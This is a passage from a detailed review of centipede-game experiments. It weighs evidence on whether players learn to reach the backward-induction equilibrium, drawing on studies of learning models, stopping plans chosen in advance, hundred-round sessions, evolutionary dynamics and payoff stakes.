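| Pasadena, four-node | 2.89 | 2.71 |
| Caltech, six-node | 4.15 | 3.49 |
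| Pasadena, six-node | 4.39 | 4.36 |

In the four-node game, players at both colleges began to take earlier. A steady decline at the pooled rate of 0.067 of a node per game would have lowered each college's average by about a third of a node, and chance could easily explain the difference between that and each college's actual change. In the six-node game, the Caltech average fell by two thirds of a node while the Pasadena average barely changed. This supports Nagel and Tang's complaint that pooling sessions can hide large differences between them.

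Ho and Su suggest that the Caltech students learned faster because they were more sophisticated. But each Caltech row comes from a single session of 20 students, so the difference could just as well be due to the particular sessions as to the colleges.

The timing doesn't fit the model well either. The model predicts one jump after round 2, but Westveld and Hoff found a roughly steady decline in the four-node game. After the jump, no Caltech game should get past node 3, yet 15 of the 80 later four-node games did. The model accommodates such exceptions by treating 29% of endings as random.

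Kawagoe and Takizawa compared level-k with a QRE model that included altruists, using first-round play from several experiments. According to Iriberri and colleagues, level-k did better when the pot grew, and the two models did about equally well when it stayed constant.

Evans and Prokopenko fitted models to part of McKelvey and Palfrey's data and tested them on the rest. One was the cognitive hierarchy model, in which a player expects opponents at every lower level of reasoning, not just the level below. Its prediction error was close to that of QRE in the four-node game (0.611 against 0.606) but much lower in the six-node game (0.439 against 1.120). A model that put everyone at the same level predicted poorly in both games. The four-node data, which provide most of the evidence for learning, therefore don't show whether limited reasoning or random error better explains the passing.

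### Payoffs that separate the explanations

Iriberri and colleagues designed games in which the explanations predict different moves. They had 151 people at the University of the Basque Country play 16 six-node centipede games, choosing in advance where to stop in each. The total payoff grew in eight games, stayed constant in two, shrank in two, and both rose and fell in the other four. Half the games began with an equal split. In some games, passing was attractive only to players in one of the two roles.

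These changes made a large difference. In the usual doubling game, 4% of first movers took at node 1, compared with 64% in one of the shrinking games. Taking at once in that game fits the backward solution, but first movers at level 2 or level 3 would also do it, and so would altruists, since passing destroys money.

The researchers then estimated which mix of player types best explained everyone's choices. They made one estimate assuming that a player who errs is equally likely to choose any plan, and another assuming that costlier mistakes are rarer.

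| Type | Mistakes equally likely | Costly mistakes rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 31% | 43% |
| Level 2 | 21% | 8% |
| Level 3 | 11% | 6% |
| QRE | 27% | 29% |
| Always takes at once | 8% | 11% |
| Optimist, who hopes for the largest payoff | 3% | 3% |

Level-k players make up around 60% of the group in both columns, but the share at each level depends a good deal on the model's assumptions about mistakes. Those shares are therefore an unreliable baseline for measuring whether people later reason one step further.

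The level-k players also often depart from their supposed rule. Under the first assumption, the estimated error rates imply that a level-1 player chooses the predicted plan about 55% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Iriberri and colleagues write that level-k and QRE can "fully" explain most non-equilibrium choices, which seems too strong when people break the rule nearly half the time.

Their finding that preferences hardly matter also needs some care. When they allowed for milder concern about the other player's payoff, they classified 14% of people as having it. But those people behaved almost exactly like selfish equilibrium players, so their concern explained little of the passing. Healy found much more generosity by asking players directly how they valued each ending, but most of it was in the low-risk game, where players could help the other player by giving up unusually little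 of their own payoff.

The participants received no feedback until they had finished all 16 games, so the results describe how people approach an unfamiliar centipede game and can't show whether anyone learns to reason more steps ahead with practice.

Having students play one of these games before and after practice would test whether they learn to reason more steps ahead much better than McKelvey and Palfrey's games do. In this game, a level-1 first mover takes at node 1, a level-2 first mover waits until node 5, and a level-3 first mover takes at node 1 again. A student who learned to reason two steps instead of one would therefore take later. In McKelvey and Palfrey's games, an extra step of reasoning can only make a player take earlier or change nothing, so its effect is easy to confuse with that of boredom, caution or a run of disappointing opponents.

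### Choosing a stopping node in advance

How experimenters collect choices can also affect when players take. García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2020), in *Hot versus cold behavior in centipede games*, compared people who moved in turn with people who chose their stopping nodes in advance. The two methods gave different results in two of four games, and in both, people who moved in turn stopped earlier.

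Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*. They had 192 participants at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine, play six six-node games in three ways. Players either moved in turn, marked take or pass in advance for each of their three nodes, or picked one of four plans: take at their first, second or third node, or never take. Standard game theory predicts taking at node 1 in all three cases.

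If we count a game where nobody takes as ending at step 7, games ended on average at step 3.86 both when players moved in turn and when they marked every node. When players picked a plan, the average was step 4.00, significantly later than with either of the other two methods.

A level-0 player offers a neat explanation, because what it means to choose at random depends on the options:

| How a level-0 player chooses | Takes at first own node | Takes at second | Takes at third | Never takes |
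|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take or pass at each node | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| One of four plans | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Random players stay in the game longer when they pick one plan for the whole game than when they choose separately at each node, so players who expect to meet some of them have more reason to wait. Marking every node in advance still requires a separate choice at each one, so the explanation predicts no difference between that method and moving in turn.

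One of Hu and colleagues' constant-sum games shows how this can change a decision. With the total scaled to $2, the second mover can take $1.20 at node 2. If he passes, he gets $0.64 if the first mover takes at node 3, or $1.49 if she passes and he takes at node 4. Passing is therefore worthwhile if she is more than about 66% likely to pass at node 3. If a level-0 first mover chooses at random at each node, she passes at node 3 with probability one half, so a level-1 second mover takes at node 2. If she instead picked one of her four plans at random at the start, three are still possible after her first pass, and two of those pass at node 3. The probability is then two thirds, so a level-1 second mover waits until node 4 to take.

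The results only partly support this. In all six games, play ended at least as late on average when players made plans as when they moved in turn, but the difference was statistically significant only in the two constant-sum games. Hu and colleagues chose three games where they expected large effects and three where they expected small ones, but the effects were no larger in the first three. In one game, play also ended later when players marked every node than when they moved in turn, which the level-0 explanation doesn't predict.

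A model that combined levels of reasoning with random errors fitted the choices best, with a log-likelihood of −3,927. Leaving out the levels lowered it to −3,986, and leaving out the errors lowered it to −4,270. Differences in reasoning seem to matter here, but errors matter much more.

Moving in turn always came last, after participants had played the same games by the other two methods. Practice could therefore partly explain why they took earlier when moving in turn, even though they had received no feedback. The comparison between picking a plan and marking every node doesn't have this problem, because half the sessions used each order, and it shows a gap of the same size.

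### What this means for comparing studies of learning

The gap of 0.14 of a node is small, but it equals about two games' worth of the decline that Westveld and Hoff measured. Students who move in turn may look closer to the backward solution than students who choose a plan in advance, even if they have learned no more. Nagel and Tang's students chose their stopping nodes in advance, so their later endings don't by themselves show that they learned more slowly than McKelvey and Palfrey's students.

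A trend within one study is safer, as long as the method stays the same. Advance choices also help researchers study individuals. When Hu and colleagues' participants moved in turn, the researchers could see the stopping plan in only 730 of 1,152 cases. With advance choices, they could see every plan, so in a repeated game they could tell whether each player's plan had changed.

The method of recording choices doesn't fully explain the disagreement about learning, however. In the online supplement to *Hot versus cold behavior in centipede games*, García-Pola and colleagues report results for people who moved in turn for ten rounds, as McKelvey and Palfrey's students had. Three of the four games showed no trend, and in the fourth the average ending came about 0.04 of a node earlier each round.

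One of the three without a trend was McKelvey and Palfrey's six-node game, played by a different group. Over 449 plays, the average ending node changed by about 0.001 per round, with a margin of error of about ±0.03. That range excludes a decline as fast as the 0.067 per round in the 1992 four-node games. These players stopped at about node 3 on average from the start, earlier than McKelvey and Palfrey's six-node students did in their first two rounds, so they may have had less to learn.

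## Does play reach the equilibrium after a hundred rounds?

The decline in the four-node games covers only ten rounds, so any forecast for round 100 depends on the formula used to extend it. Nagel and Tang had 60 students at the University of Bonn play a longer centipede game for a hundred rounds. The students hardly ever took at node 1, and in four of the five sessions they showed no tendency to take earlier as the rounds went by.

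### A hundred rounds in Bonn

Each session had six first movers and six second movers, who kept their roles throughout. A computer paired them at random in every round, and both players chose in advance where to take. First movers picked an odd number from 1 to 13 and second movers an even number from 2 to 14. The smaller number decided where the game ended, and choosing 13 or 14 meant never taking. Hu and colleagues credit Nagel and Tang with the first centipede experiment to have players choose in advance.

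The game had twelve nodes, but its first and last endings paid in the same proportions as those of McKelvey and Palfrey's six-node game, so the pot grew more slowly, by about 40% with each pass. A first mover got 4 points for taking at node 1, 32 at node 7, 64 at node 9 and 256 if nobody took. If she passed at node 7 and the second mover took at node 8, she got 11. At most nodes, passing was worthwhile only if the other player was more than about 40% likely to pass in reply, compared with about 14% in the four-node game.

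After each round, players learned only the smaller number and the two payoffs. So a player who took first never found out how long the opponent had planned to wait, just as in ordinary play.

The table shows the first movers' choices across all five sessions and the average points each plan would have earned against the second movers' pooled choices.

| First mover's plan | Share of choices | Average points per round |
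|---|---|---|
| Take at node 1 | 0.5% | 4 |
| Take at node 3 | 1.6% | 8 |
| Take at node 5 | 5.4% | 16 |
| Take at node 7 | 26.1% | 28 |
| Take at node 9 | 33.1% | 38 |
| Take at node 11 | 22.5% | 39 |
| Never take | 10.8% | 37 |

Second movers behaved similarly. They planned to take at node 2 in 0.9% of rounds and at node 8 or node 10 in nearly two thirds.

First movers had little reason to choose the equilibrium plan, since it earned about a tenth as much as the most popular one. They took at node 1 fourteen times before the final round, and the same student took there again in the next round only once. Students earned 17.70 German marks on average. If every round had ended at node 1, a first mover would have earned 2 marks and a second mover half a mark.

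The late plans look slightly more profitable in the table than they were for most students, because two second movers in one session stopped taking altogether after rounds 12 and 44. Without that session, taking at node 9 was the most profitable plan, at about 34 points. Those two students also moved as far from the backward induction solution as the game allows, and they did so after gaining experience with the game.

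Nagel and Tang plotted the average ending for every block of ten rounds. The average drifted down in only one session, and only slightly. If it had fallen at the four-node students' rate of 0.067 of a node per round, it would have dropped by more than six nodes over the session, which would have been obvious on the plot. They also estimated the QRE precision parameter for each block, and it did not rise.

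One weakness of the design is that students met each of their six opponents about 17 times. The pairings were anonymous, but in such a small group a student could hope that waiting would encourage others to wait. Nagel and Tang reply that McKelvey and Palfrey's six-node sessions, where nobody met the same opponent twice, showed no significant decline either. But those sessions were too small to show one reliably, so repeated meetings could account for some of the late taking in Bonn.

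### What the models' scores measure

Individual students might have been learning even though the average showed no trend. Nagel and Tang compared several models of how a student chooses from one round to the next. For every choice, they compared the probability a model gave each of the seven plans with 1 for the plan the student chose and 0 for the others, then added up the squared differences. The score is 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 if the model gave a wrong plan a probability of 1.

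| Model | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | 1.99 |
| Fictitious play | 1.32 |
| All seven plans equally likely | 0.86 |
| QRE | 0.79 |
| Simple reinforcement | 0.57 |
| Power reinforcement | 0.56 |
| Each student's own average | 0.54 |

In fictitious play, a player tracks what opponents have done and chooses the best reply to that record. The model always predicts one plan with certainty, so it scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong. Its average of 1.32 means that it predicted the right plan about 34% of the time. Random guessing would be right only 14% of the time, yet it gets a better score because it gives every plan the same probability. The score therefore makes fictitious play look worse than it is, although Nagel and Tang cite other work in which the ranking of models held after a correction for this.

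Reinforcement learners repeat plans that have earned them many points, and they don't need to think about their opponents. In the simple version, each plan starts with a tally of 50 points. After every round, all the tallies shrink by 10%, and the plan that the student used gains the points it earned. The chance of choosing a plan is then its share of the total. If a first mover plans to take at node 9 in the first round and earns 64 points by doing so, her chance of choosing node 9 again rises from 14% to 29%. If the second mover instead takes at node 8 and leaves her with 11 points, her chance still rises, to 17%. The power version adds a second adjustable number, which in this case makes the differences between the tallies matter less.

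The reinforcement models predict much better than QRE, but mostly for reasons unrelated to learning. QRE gives every student in a role the same probabilities in every round. The best prediction of that kind, the actual average for everyone in the role, would score about 0.76, so QRE's 0.79 is close to the limit. To do much better, a model has to distinguish one student from another, which the reinforcement models do by using each student's own past choices.

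The better comparison is the last row of the table, which describes each student by how often they chose each plan over the whole session and assumes that these frequencies never changed. It shows how well someone could predict the students' choices without allowing for any learning, and power reinforcement predicts them no better. The row isn't a rival theory, because Nagel and Tang could calculate it only after the session, using six numbers for each student.

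The simple reinforcement model would predict choices well even if students never learned. Suppose each student picked at random from a fixed personal mix of plans. The model's predictions follow recent choices, so they would come close to that mix. If we ignore the extra weight the model gives to larger payoffs, its score would be about 5% worse than that of the mix itself, or 0.57, which is what it actually scored. The score is therefore weak evidence that students learned from their payoffs, since a model that only tracked their habits would fit about as well.

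### Later after taking first, earlier after the opponent did

Better evidence of learning comes from what students did immediately after each kind of result. Nagel and Tang tested learning direction theory, which the economists Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had developed for repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In this theory, a player looks back at the last round and considers which direction of change would have improved the result. If the player then changes their choice, they tend to change it in that direction.

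In the centipede game, the direction depends on who took first. If a first mover takes at node 9 before her opponent does, she knows that taking earlier would have paid less and suspects that waiting might have paid more. If the second mover takes at node 8, she knows that she should have taken at node 7. The theory therefore predicts that players will take later after taking first and earlier after an opponent took first. These are the first movers' choices in the following round, for the three most common plans:

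| Plan in this round | Next plan after taking first (earlier / same / later) | Next plan after the opponent took first (earlier / same / later) |
|---|---|---|
| Node 7 | 5% / 60% / 35% | 32% / 48% / 20% |
| Node 9 | 9% / 62% / 29% | 38% / 48% / 13% |
| Node 11 | 17% / 60% / 23% | 44% / 43% / 12% |

Students most often repeated their previous plan, except when a first mover had planned to stop at node 11 and the opponent stopped earlier. But students who changed their plan mostly moved in the predicted direction, usually by one step.

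Nagel and Tang also checked the pattern student by student. After taking first, all 60 were more likely to move to a later node than an earlier one, and after an opponent took first, 55 of them were more likely to move earlier. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because students with fixed habits would produce the same result. Someone who chooses among nodes 7, 9 and 11 at random is most likely to take first after picking node 7, and the next pick can then only be the same or later. In Nagel and Tang's simulations of the simple reinforcement model, which has no rule about direction, players moved to an earlier node about twice as often after an opponent took first as after taking first themselves. For the real students, the ratio was about three to one.

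The table avoids most of this difficulty by comparing students who had just chosen the same node. Within a session, a random draw decided whether their opponent took first. But sessions differed, and a student who chose node 9 in an early-taking group was more likely both to have an opponent take first and to choose an earlier node next time anyway. If students had simply redrawn their choices each round from their own session's overall mix, these differences would have made moves to an earlier node about 1.6 times as common after the opponent took first. At node 9 they were four times as common, so students do seem to have been reacting to the last result.

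McKelvey and Palfrey had earlier described two students whose switching between nodes looked irregular. They attributed it to some degree of randomness, since neither altruists nor updating between games could explain it. Nagel and Tang point out that both students switched in the way that learning direction theory predicts.

This kind of learning can keep play in the middle of the game indefinitely. Whenever the game ends with a take, one player has a reason to wait longer next time and the other has a reason to hurry, so the average falls only if the second effect is stronger. Combining both kinds of result, first movers who had planned to take at node 7 moved about half a node later on average, and those who had planned to take at node 11 moved about 0.7 of a node earlier. At node 9 the two effects cancelled almost exactly. (Fixed habits would also pull extreme choices back towards the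 middle, so reactions to the last result explain only part of these figures.)

Students who took very early rarely kept doing so. Those who took at node 3 moved more than three nodes later on average in the next round. Nagel and Tang conclude that play is unlikely to settle at the equilibrium even in a much longer session. Students also changed their plans less often over time. After about round 50, repeating the previous choice was the most common response in nearly every situation, so by then most had settled into a habit some way from node 1.

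A full model of this behaviour has to account for payoffs that players don't observe. In Camerer and Ho's model, players also reinforce plans they didn't use, according to what those plans would have earned. A player who has just taken first knows this only for earlier nodes, where taking would always have earned less. Nagel and Tang note that if the model used only known payoffs, such a player would be more likely to switch to an earlier node than to a later one, the opposite of what the students did. Camerer and Ho suggested assigning later nodes some value from the range of payoffs they might have brought.

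In *Individual Differences in EWA Learning with Partial Payoff Information*, Ho, Wang and Camerer (2008) used Nagel and Tang's data to estimate the experience-weighted attraction (EWA) model separately for each player. The model predicted play better when it assumed that players guessed at the payoffs they had missed. The players fell into two groups, and neither matched pure reinforcement or pure belief learning. A single learning rule for all 60 students would therefore have hidden differences in how they responded to experience.

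### Why fictitious play leads to the equilibrium

Fictitious play predicts that players will eventually take at node 1. A second mover always has a better reply than never taking, so that plan becomes rarer in the tally. Once it is rare enough, first movers do better to take at node 11 than to hold out for 256 points. Second movers then start taking before node 12, and the same process repeats back to node 1. The players don't need to understand this argument, since each one only makes the best reply to past play.

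Play would move toward the equilibrium slowly. Suppose second movers have waited until node 10 for ten rounds and now start taking at node 8. A first mover who weights all her past rounds equally needs about 15 more rounds before she stops passing at node 7, because until then more than 40% of the second movers she has met passed at node 8. The next step back takes about 38 rounds and the one after that about 96, so only two steps fit into a hundred rounds.

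In Nagel and Tang's best-fitting version, each round counts 5% less than the one after it. A step then takes about 18 rounds, and play would fall by five or six nodes over the session. These figures are rough because they assume that everyone in a role moves together. Still, no fall of that size occurred in Bonn, where it would have been obvious.

The argument also requires nearly everyone to play this way. A single fictitious player who joined the Bonn students and tallied their choices would have settled around node 9, 10 or 11, because those choices earned the most. The students probably kept no such tally. Nagel and Tang's version used the choices of the whole opposing group, which the students never saw, and they called up the record of their own past rounds only about 6% of the time.

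### When experience can't correct a mistake

Even a careful learner can keep a wrong belief if play never produces evidence against it. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player makes a best reply to their beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them, but those beliefs may be wrong about nodes that play doesn't reach. A Nash equilibrium is stricter because it requires each player's plan to be a best reply to what the others would actually do.

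In the centipede game, a first mover who trusts second movers too much will pass, lose the larger share and learn from her mistake, but one who takes at once never learns that she was too cautious. Long experience can therefore correct too much trust but not too much caution, which would push play towards node 1 for a reason that has little to do with backward induction.

Gamba and Regner (2019), in *Preferences-dependent Learning in the Centipede Game*, tested this over forty rounds by varying what players learned about past play. When players chose in advance and saw statistics only on their own games, selfish players kept taking earlier than others. Gamba and Regner attribute this to selfish players trusting their opponents less than the opponents' behaviour warranted. When players could also see statistics for the whole group, selfish players passed more often and the differences disappeared.

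Better information moved selfish players away from the backward solution. In the first condition they took early because of a mistaken belief, but this would still count as successful learning if learning is defined, as usual, as movement towards equilibrium. The Bonn students had the same kind of private feedback, but they often tried a later node after taking first, so they had more chance to discover that others were willing to wait.

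### Why the equilibrium may not hold

Theorists have also modeled where play should end up in large populations whose members keep adjusting. Many of these models use selection dynamics, in which plans that earn more gain share from plans that earn less. In the best-known, the replicator dynamic, a plan's share grows in proportion to how far its earnings exceed the average.

Ponti (2000) proves in *Cycles of Learning in the Centipede Game* that play converges to the backward induction solution for a broad class of learning processes. But he also shows that the solution is unstable, and more so in longer games.

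In the four-node game, once every first mover takes at node 1, second movers' plans no longer affect anyone's earnings, so selection stops removing those who would pass at node 2. If chance or players' careless experimentation raises their share above one in seven, a first mover who passes at node 1 and takes at node 3 earns more on average than one who takes immediately. Passing then spreads until taking earlier becomes more profitable again. Ponti's simulations of a three-node game with small disturbances produce cycles of this kind, in which play approaches the equilibrium and then leaves it.

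In *The Dynamic (In)Stability of Backwards Induction*, Cressman and Schlag similarly find that the replicator dynamic with rare mutations (small random changes in the shares of the plans) fully justifies the backward solution only in simple games. Without mutations, play reaches a Nash equilibrium in the long run if every plan is present at the start, but players may still hold poor plans for nodes they never reach. Cressman and Schlag guarantee a stable set of states in which play follows the backward solution only for games with at most three consecutive nodes. They also construct a longer game in which some paths start close to the backward solution but move away and never return. McKelvey and Palfrey's shortest game has four nodes, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

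Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion. Hart (1999), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction*, proves that backward induction is the only evolutionarily stable outcome when mutations are rare and populations are large. Xu (2013), in *The Instability of Backward Induction in Evolutionary Dynamics*, shows that it may fail to be stable in large populations. We can infer little from either result about the Bonn sessions, which had only six students on each side, so one student's whim changed a sixth of the group the other side faced.

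### Players who judge plans by trying them

In the models so far, players or populations respond to how well plans do on average. Real players see only a few results, and *Best experienced payoff dynamics and cooperation in the centipede game* (Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2019) shows that this can make lasting cooperation the expected result. In the paper's model, a player who reconsiders tries each available plan a fixed number of times, each time against a new opponent, and adopts the one with the highest total payoff.

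Suppose each plan gets one trial and nearly everyone takes at the first opportunity. In the four-node game, a second mover's three plans then usually earn the same small amount, because the first mover takes before the second can move. Occasionally, though, a second mover meets a first mover who passes, and he adopts whichever plan he was trying at the time. That plan may well be never taking, even though taking at node 4 would always have earned at least as much. When such players are very rare, second movers adopt never taking about twice as fast as they abandon it. Passing spreads, and as more players on one side pass, passing becomes more rewarding for the other side.

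Sandholm and colleagues prove that with one trial per plan, play moves away from the backward solution in every centipede game of three or more nodes. For games of three to six nodes, they also prove that there is exactly one other resting point and that it is stable. Their calculations for games of up to 20 nodes give the same result. At this resting point, players keep changing plans, but the share using each plan stays constant.

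With one trial, only the ranking of the payoffs matters, and McKelvey and Palfrey's four-node game has the same ranking as the version Sandholm and colleagues analysed. At the stable point, the model's take rates at the four nodes are 11%, 34%, 57% and 63%. Although nothing in the model was fitted to the data, these are surprisingly close to the students' first-round rates of 0%, 28%, 52% and 70%. But the students' rates then moved away from the model's, reaching 54% at node 2 and 83% at node 3 in the last round. Learning from single trials could explain why so many students passed, but not why they passed less often over time.

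For longer games, the model predicts even later endings than Nagel and Tang observed in Bonn. At any resting point other than the backward solution, more than 96% of games reach one of the last five endings, compared with about 40% in Bonn. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the Bonn game because the pot grew too slowly. It requires a late ending to be better than an early one even for the player who gets the smaller share, but a first mover in Bonn got 11 points if her opponent took at node 8 and 16 if she took at node 5.

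More trials bring more early taking, but the backward induction equilibrium remains fragile. In a game with an even number of nodes, it is unstable until the number of trials per plan exceeds the number of nodes. It is then technically stable, but in the four-node game with up to 100 trials, fewer than one in 10,000 possible starting points lead to it, and a change of plan by 0.2% of first movers is enough to upset it. With 50 trials, play cycles, and the share of first movers who pass at node 1 varies between 50% and 83%. With 200 trials, that share varies between 16% and 45%.

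Students in a laboratory try each plan far fewer than 200 times. Someone who divided ten four-node games evenly among three plans would try each about three times, and a Bonn student who divided a hundred rounds evenly among seven plans would try each about 14 times. Izquierdo and Izquierdo Millán (2022) show in *"Test two, choose the better" leads to high cooperation* that players can cooperate on even less evidence, when each compares only two plans.

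The predictions differ mainly because the players in these models have different information. Sandholm and colleagues cite a result by Xu that play would converge to taking at node 1 if everyone always knew exactly how the other population was playing and made the best reply. Players who rely on a handful of their own results can keep passing indefinitely. Students in an experiment are much more like these players, so a failure to converge in a hundred rounds needn't mean that they were ignoring their payoffs.

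### How far this tests the forecast from ten games

In Westveld and Hoff's fitted curves, nearly every first mover takes at node 1 well before game 100. Klaus Zauner had made a similar forecast from his own error model, with convergence after about 80 rounds. Nagel and Tang treat their results as evidence against his forecast, and they are right about their own game.

The evidence also counts against the idea behind both forecasts, that practice keeps making players more precise. The Bonn students' precision didn't rise, although they had ten times as much practice as McKelvey and Palfrey's students. Since precision can stay flat for a hundred rounds in one centipede game, a formula's fit to the first ten rounds of another isn't enough to justify using it to forecast later rounds.

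The four-node students might still have reached the equilibrium in a hundred rounds. They were much closer to it, since their games ended at node 2.4 on average by the last round, while most Bonn games ended between nodes 6 and 10. On the other hand, the Bonn payoffs made early taking easier to learn. A first mover there should take at node 1 once two thirds of second movers take at node 2, whereas in the four-node game the threshold is six in seven. Nagel and Tang also ran five sessions with the payoffs of McKelvey and Palfrey's six-node game, which would make a closer comparison, but they left the results out of the paper.

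The format probably did not hide a large decline. In experiments that compare the two methods, choosing in advance delays taking by a small fraction of a node, and the format was the same in round 1 and round 100. But it may have removed boredom as a cause of early taking. In Bonn, every choice took one click whatever the number, so a bored student saved no time by picking 1.

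## Which changes to the game bring play closer to the equilibrium?

The Bonn students played a hundred rounds without coming near node 1, but in some other versions of the game most players eventually take at that node. Play came much closer to the equilibrium in Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey's game, where the total payoff was fixed, and in Rapoport, Stein and colleagues' *Equilibrium play and adaptive learning in a three-person centipede game* (2003), which used three players and very large prizes. The table compares late play in these games with the last round of McKelvey and Palfrey's four-node game. The figures for the newer games come from *Incentives*, Cox and Sadiraj's chapter on how experimenters pay their participants.

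| Game | Largest prize | Games per player | Take rate at node 1, late in the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, doubling pot, four nodes | $6.40 | 9–10 | 10% (last round) |
| Two players, fixed total, six nodes | up to $2.92 | 9–10 | 70% (after the fifth game) |
| Two players, fixed total, ten nodes | up to $2.92 | 9–10 | 53% (after the fifth game) |
| Three players, growing pot, small stakes | $25.60 | 60 | 2.6% (last 15 games) |
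| Three players, growing pot, large stakes | $2,560 | 60 | 72% (last 15 games) |

Practice alone doesn't produce these differences. The three-player groups with small stakes played six times as many games as the fixed-total players but almost never ended a game at node 1.

### When passing doesn't increase the total

In the constant-sum games, taking at node 1 splits the money equally. The total never changes, but the later a player takes, the larger that player's share. Passing therefore only increases the amount that one player will gain at the other's expense.

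During the first five games, first movers took at node 1 in 46% of six-node games and 37% of ten-node games. Those early rates are weak evidence about players' reasoning, because players who flipped a coin would take half the time. The later rise to 70% and 53% is better evidence of learning. It is also much larger than the four-node game's rise from zero to 10% over a whole session.

The equilibrium here also gives both players equal shares, so a student who prefers equal shares would take at the first node without thinking about later ones. But students would have that preference from the first game, so it explains the high starting rate better than the increase.

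Fixing the total removes the chance to make the pot bigger, but it also makes passing less worthwhile for someone who cares only about their own money. At node 2 of the constant-sum game of Hu and colleagues described earlier, a selfish second mover should pass only if the first mover is at least 66% likely to pass in reply. In McKelvey and Palfrey's game, 14% is enough. A selfish player with the same expectations about strangers could therefore sensibly pass in McKelvey and Palfrey's game and take in the constant-sum game, so a difference in play between the two doesn't establish that players in the original game pass to make the pot bigger.

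Wang's experiment separates the two effects better, because the same forecasts justified passing whether the total grew or stayed fixed. Even so, second movers became more confident that first movers were rational only when the total stayed fixed. So the joint gain itself seems to matter, at least for what players come to believe about each other.

Players also took at node 1 less often in the longer, ten-node version, both early and late. Someone who understood backward induction would take there in either version, so the gap suggests that many who took there in the shorter game did so for some other reason.

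### When the other player gets nothing

In *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, Cox and James first repeated the 1992 design and then altered it in small steps. This is a more controlled way to find out which changes matter.

Cox and James report "somewhat faster" unravelling in their repeat of the original design, before any of the changes. Their summary gives no figure, so the difference could be quite small, and a new group of students might produce a small difference by chance. ExCEN's *Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* lists the instructions by treatment, including one version with the original dollar amounts and another that corrects them for inflation. Students who played for the original amounts had less at stake in real terms than the 1992 students did. Cox and James also found that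 higher stakes bring earlier unravelling, so inflation would, if anything, have delayed unravelling among these students.

Games ended earlier still when the player who didn't take got nothing. In the original game, a first mover who passes at node 1 gets twenty cents if the second mover takes at node 2. If she gets nothing instead, passing is worthwhile only when the second mover is more than 25% likely to pass, compared with 14% in the original game. The threshold rises in the same way at nodes 2 and 3.

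In the 1992 experiment, leaving nothing for the player who lost the pot would have made taking more profitable than passing at two nodes, even if the students had behaved exactly as they did. Second movers who reached node 4 passed about a quarter of the time, so passing at node 3 was worth $2.18 to a first mover, compared with $1.60 for taking. With nothing for the loser, passing would have been worth $1.57. At node 2 in the last round, the value of passing would have dropped from $0.87 to $0.53, compared with $0.80 for taking. Players who merely noticed which choice earned more would have started taking earlier at both nodes.

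Some designs go further and pay both players nothing if nobody takes. This removes a step from the backward induction argument. At node 3 of a four-node game with these rules, a first mover who passes gets nothing whether or not the second mover then takes, so she should take whatever she expects him to do. In the level-k version where the lowest type flips a coin, three steps of reasoning are then enough to make a first mover take at node 1, compared with four under the original payoffs.

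*Competitive centipede games* (Krockow, Pulford and Colman, 2015) compared four games that differed in whether the final payoffs were positive or zero and in how far apart the two players' payoffs were. Zero payoffs at the end and a wider gap both reduced cooperation, as the thresholds would predict. However, people who dislike ending up behind would also take sooner when the gap is wide.

Cox and James also tested a ten-second timer, with an automatic move for anyone who let it run out, and a price clock, which replaced the tree diagram and showed the amounts as the game reached them. Each had at most a subtle effect. According to ExCEN's list, however, the games with the timer and the clock also paid the non-taker nothing. Players in those games were already taking earlier, so there was less room for either change to make them take earlier still.

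### Three players and a prize of $2,560

A third player makes passing riskier because two people can end the game before a player's next turn. Suppose the taker's prize doubles with each pass and everyone else gets nothing. With two players, the prize is four times as large by a player's next turn, so passing is worthwhile if the opponent is more than 25% likely to pass. With three players, the prize is eight times as large, but both opponents must pass first. If they are equally likely to pass, each must be more than 35% likely to pass for passing to be worthwhile.

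The small-stakes result shows that extra risk of this kind isn't enough to bring play close to the equilibrium. Those players faced two opponents, got nothing if the game ran to the end, and had 60 games to learn from, but they took at node 1 in only 2.6% of the last 15 games. Their top prize was $25.60, the same as in McKelvey and Palfrey's six-node game.

With prizes a hundred times as large, 72% of the last 15 games ended at node 1. *Effects of Financial Incentives on the Breakdown of Mutual Trust* describes the same contrast, reporting that play in the three-player game approached equilibrium when stakes were unusually high and that reducing them produced "dramatically different patterns of behavior."

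This result is the hardest to explain by the odds that make passing a good bet, because multiplying every payoff by 100 doesn't change those odds, so the size of the amounts must matter. Large prizes may make people concentrate, or make them less willing to be generous or to pass for fun. They may also make people cautious. A student who would risk $6.40 for a chance at $25.60 might keep $640 rather than risk it for a chance at $2,560. If players near the end take for that reason, those who move just before them should take too, and the effect can spread back through the game even if no one reasoned backward from the last node.

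QRE also predicts a large effect of stakes, since it ties the frequency of errors to the dollars they cost. But it badly overestimated the effect of quadrupling the payoffs in McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment, so its success here isn't very reassuring.

Two-player games provide weaker evidence that higher stakes bring play closer to the equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey's high-stakes students took at the first node 15% of the time, but in only one session. In their study of chess players, Palacios-Huerta and Volij also had students play each other for ten times the original amounts. According to Cox and Sadiraj, these students behaved much like McKelvey and Palfrey's. El-Gamal and colleagues' first movers, who played for similar stakes, took at the first node about a third of the time. The hundredfold increase in stakes may have an effect only when combined with a third player, a final payoff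 of zero and many rounds.

Rapoport and colleagues conclude that higher payoffs, more players and more rounds all speed up unravelling. The comparison between large and small stakes directly supports only the effect of payoffs, because both games had three players and 60 rounds. The effect of a third player has to be inferred by comparing these games with two-player games in other laboratories, which differed in many other ways.

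The 72% rate also covers only the end of the session. Zacharias Maniadis, in *Aggregate Information and the Centipede Game* (2011), reports a rate of 30–40% for the high-stakes game. Both figures can be right if the lower one covers all 60 games, which would mean that players took at node 1 in somewhere between 16% and 29% of the first 45. Large prizes would then have led to gradual learning. A group that had worked out the backward solution would have had no reason to wait that long before taking at node 1.

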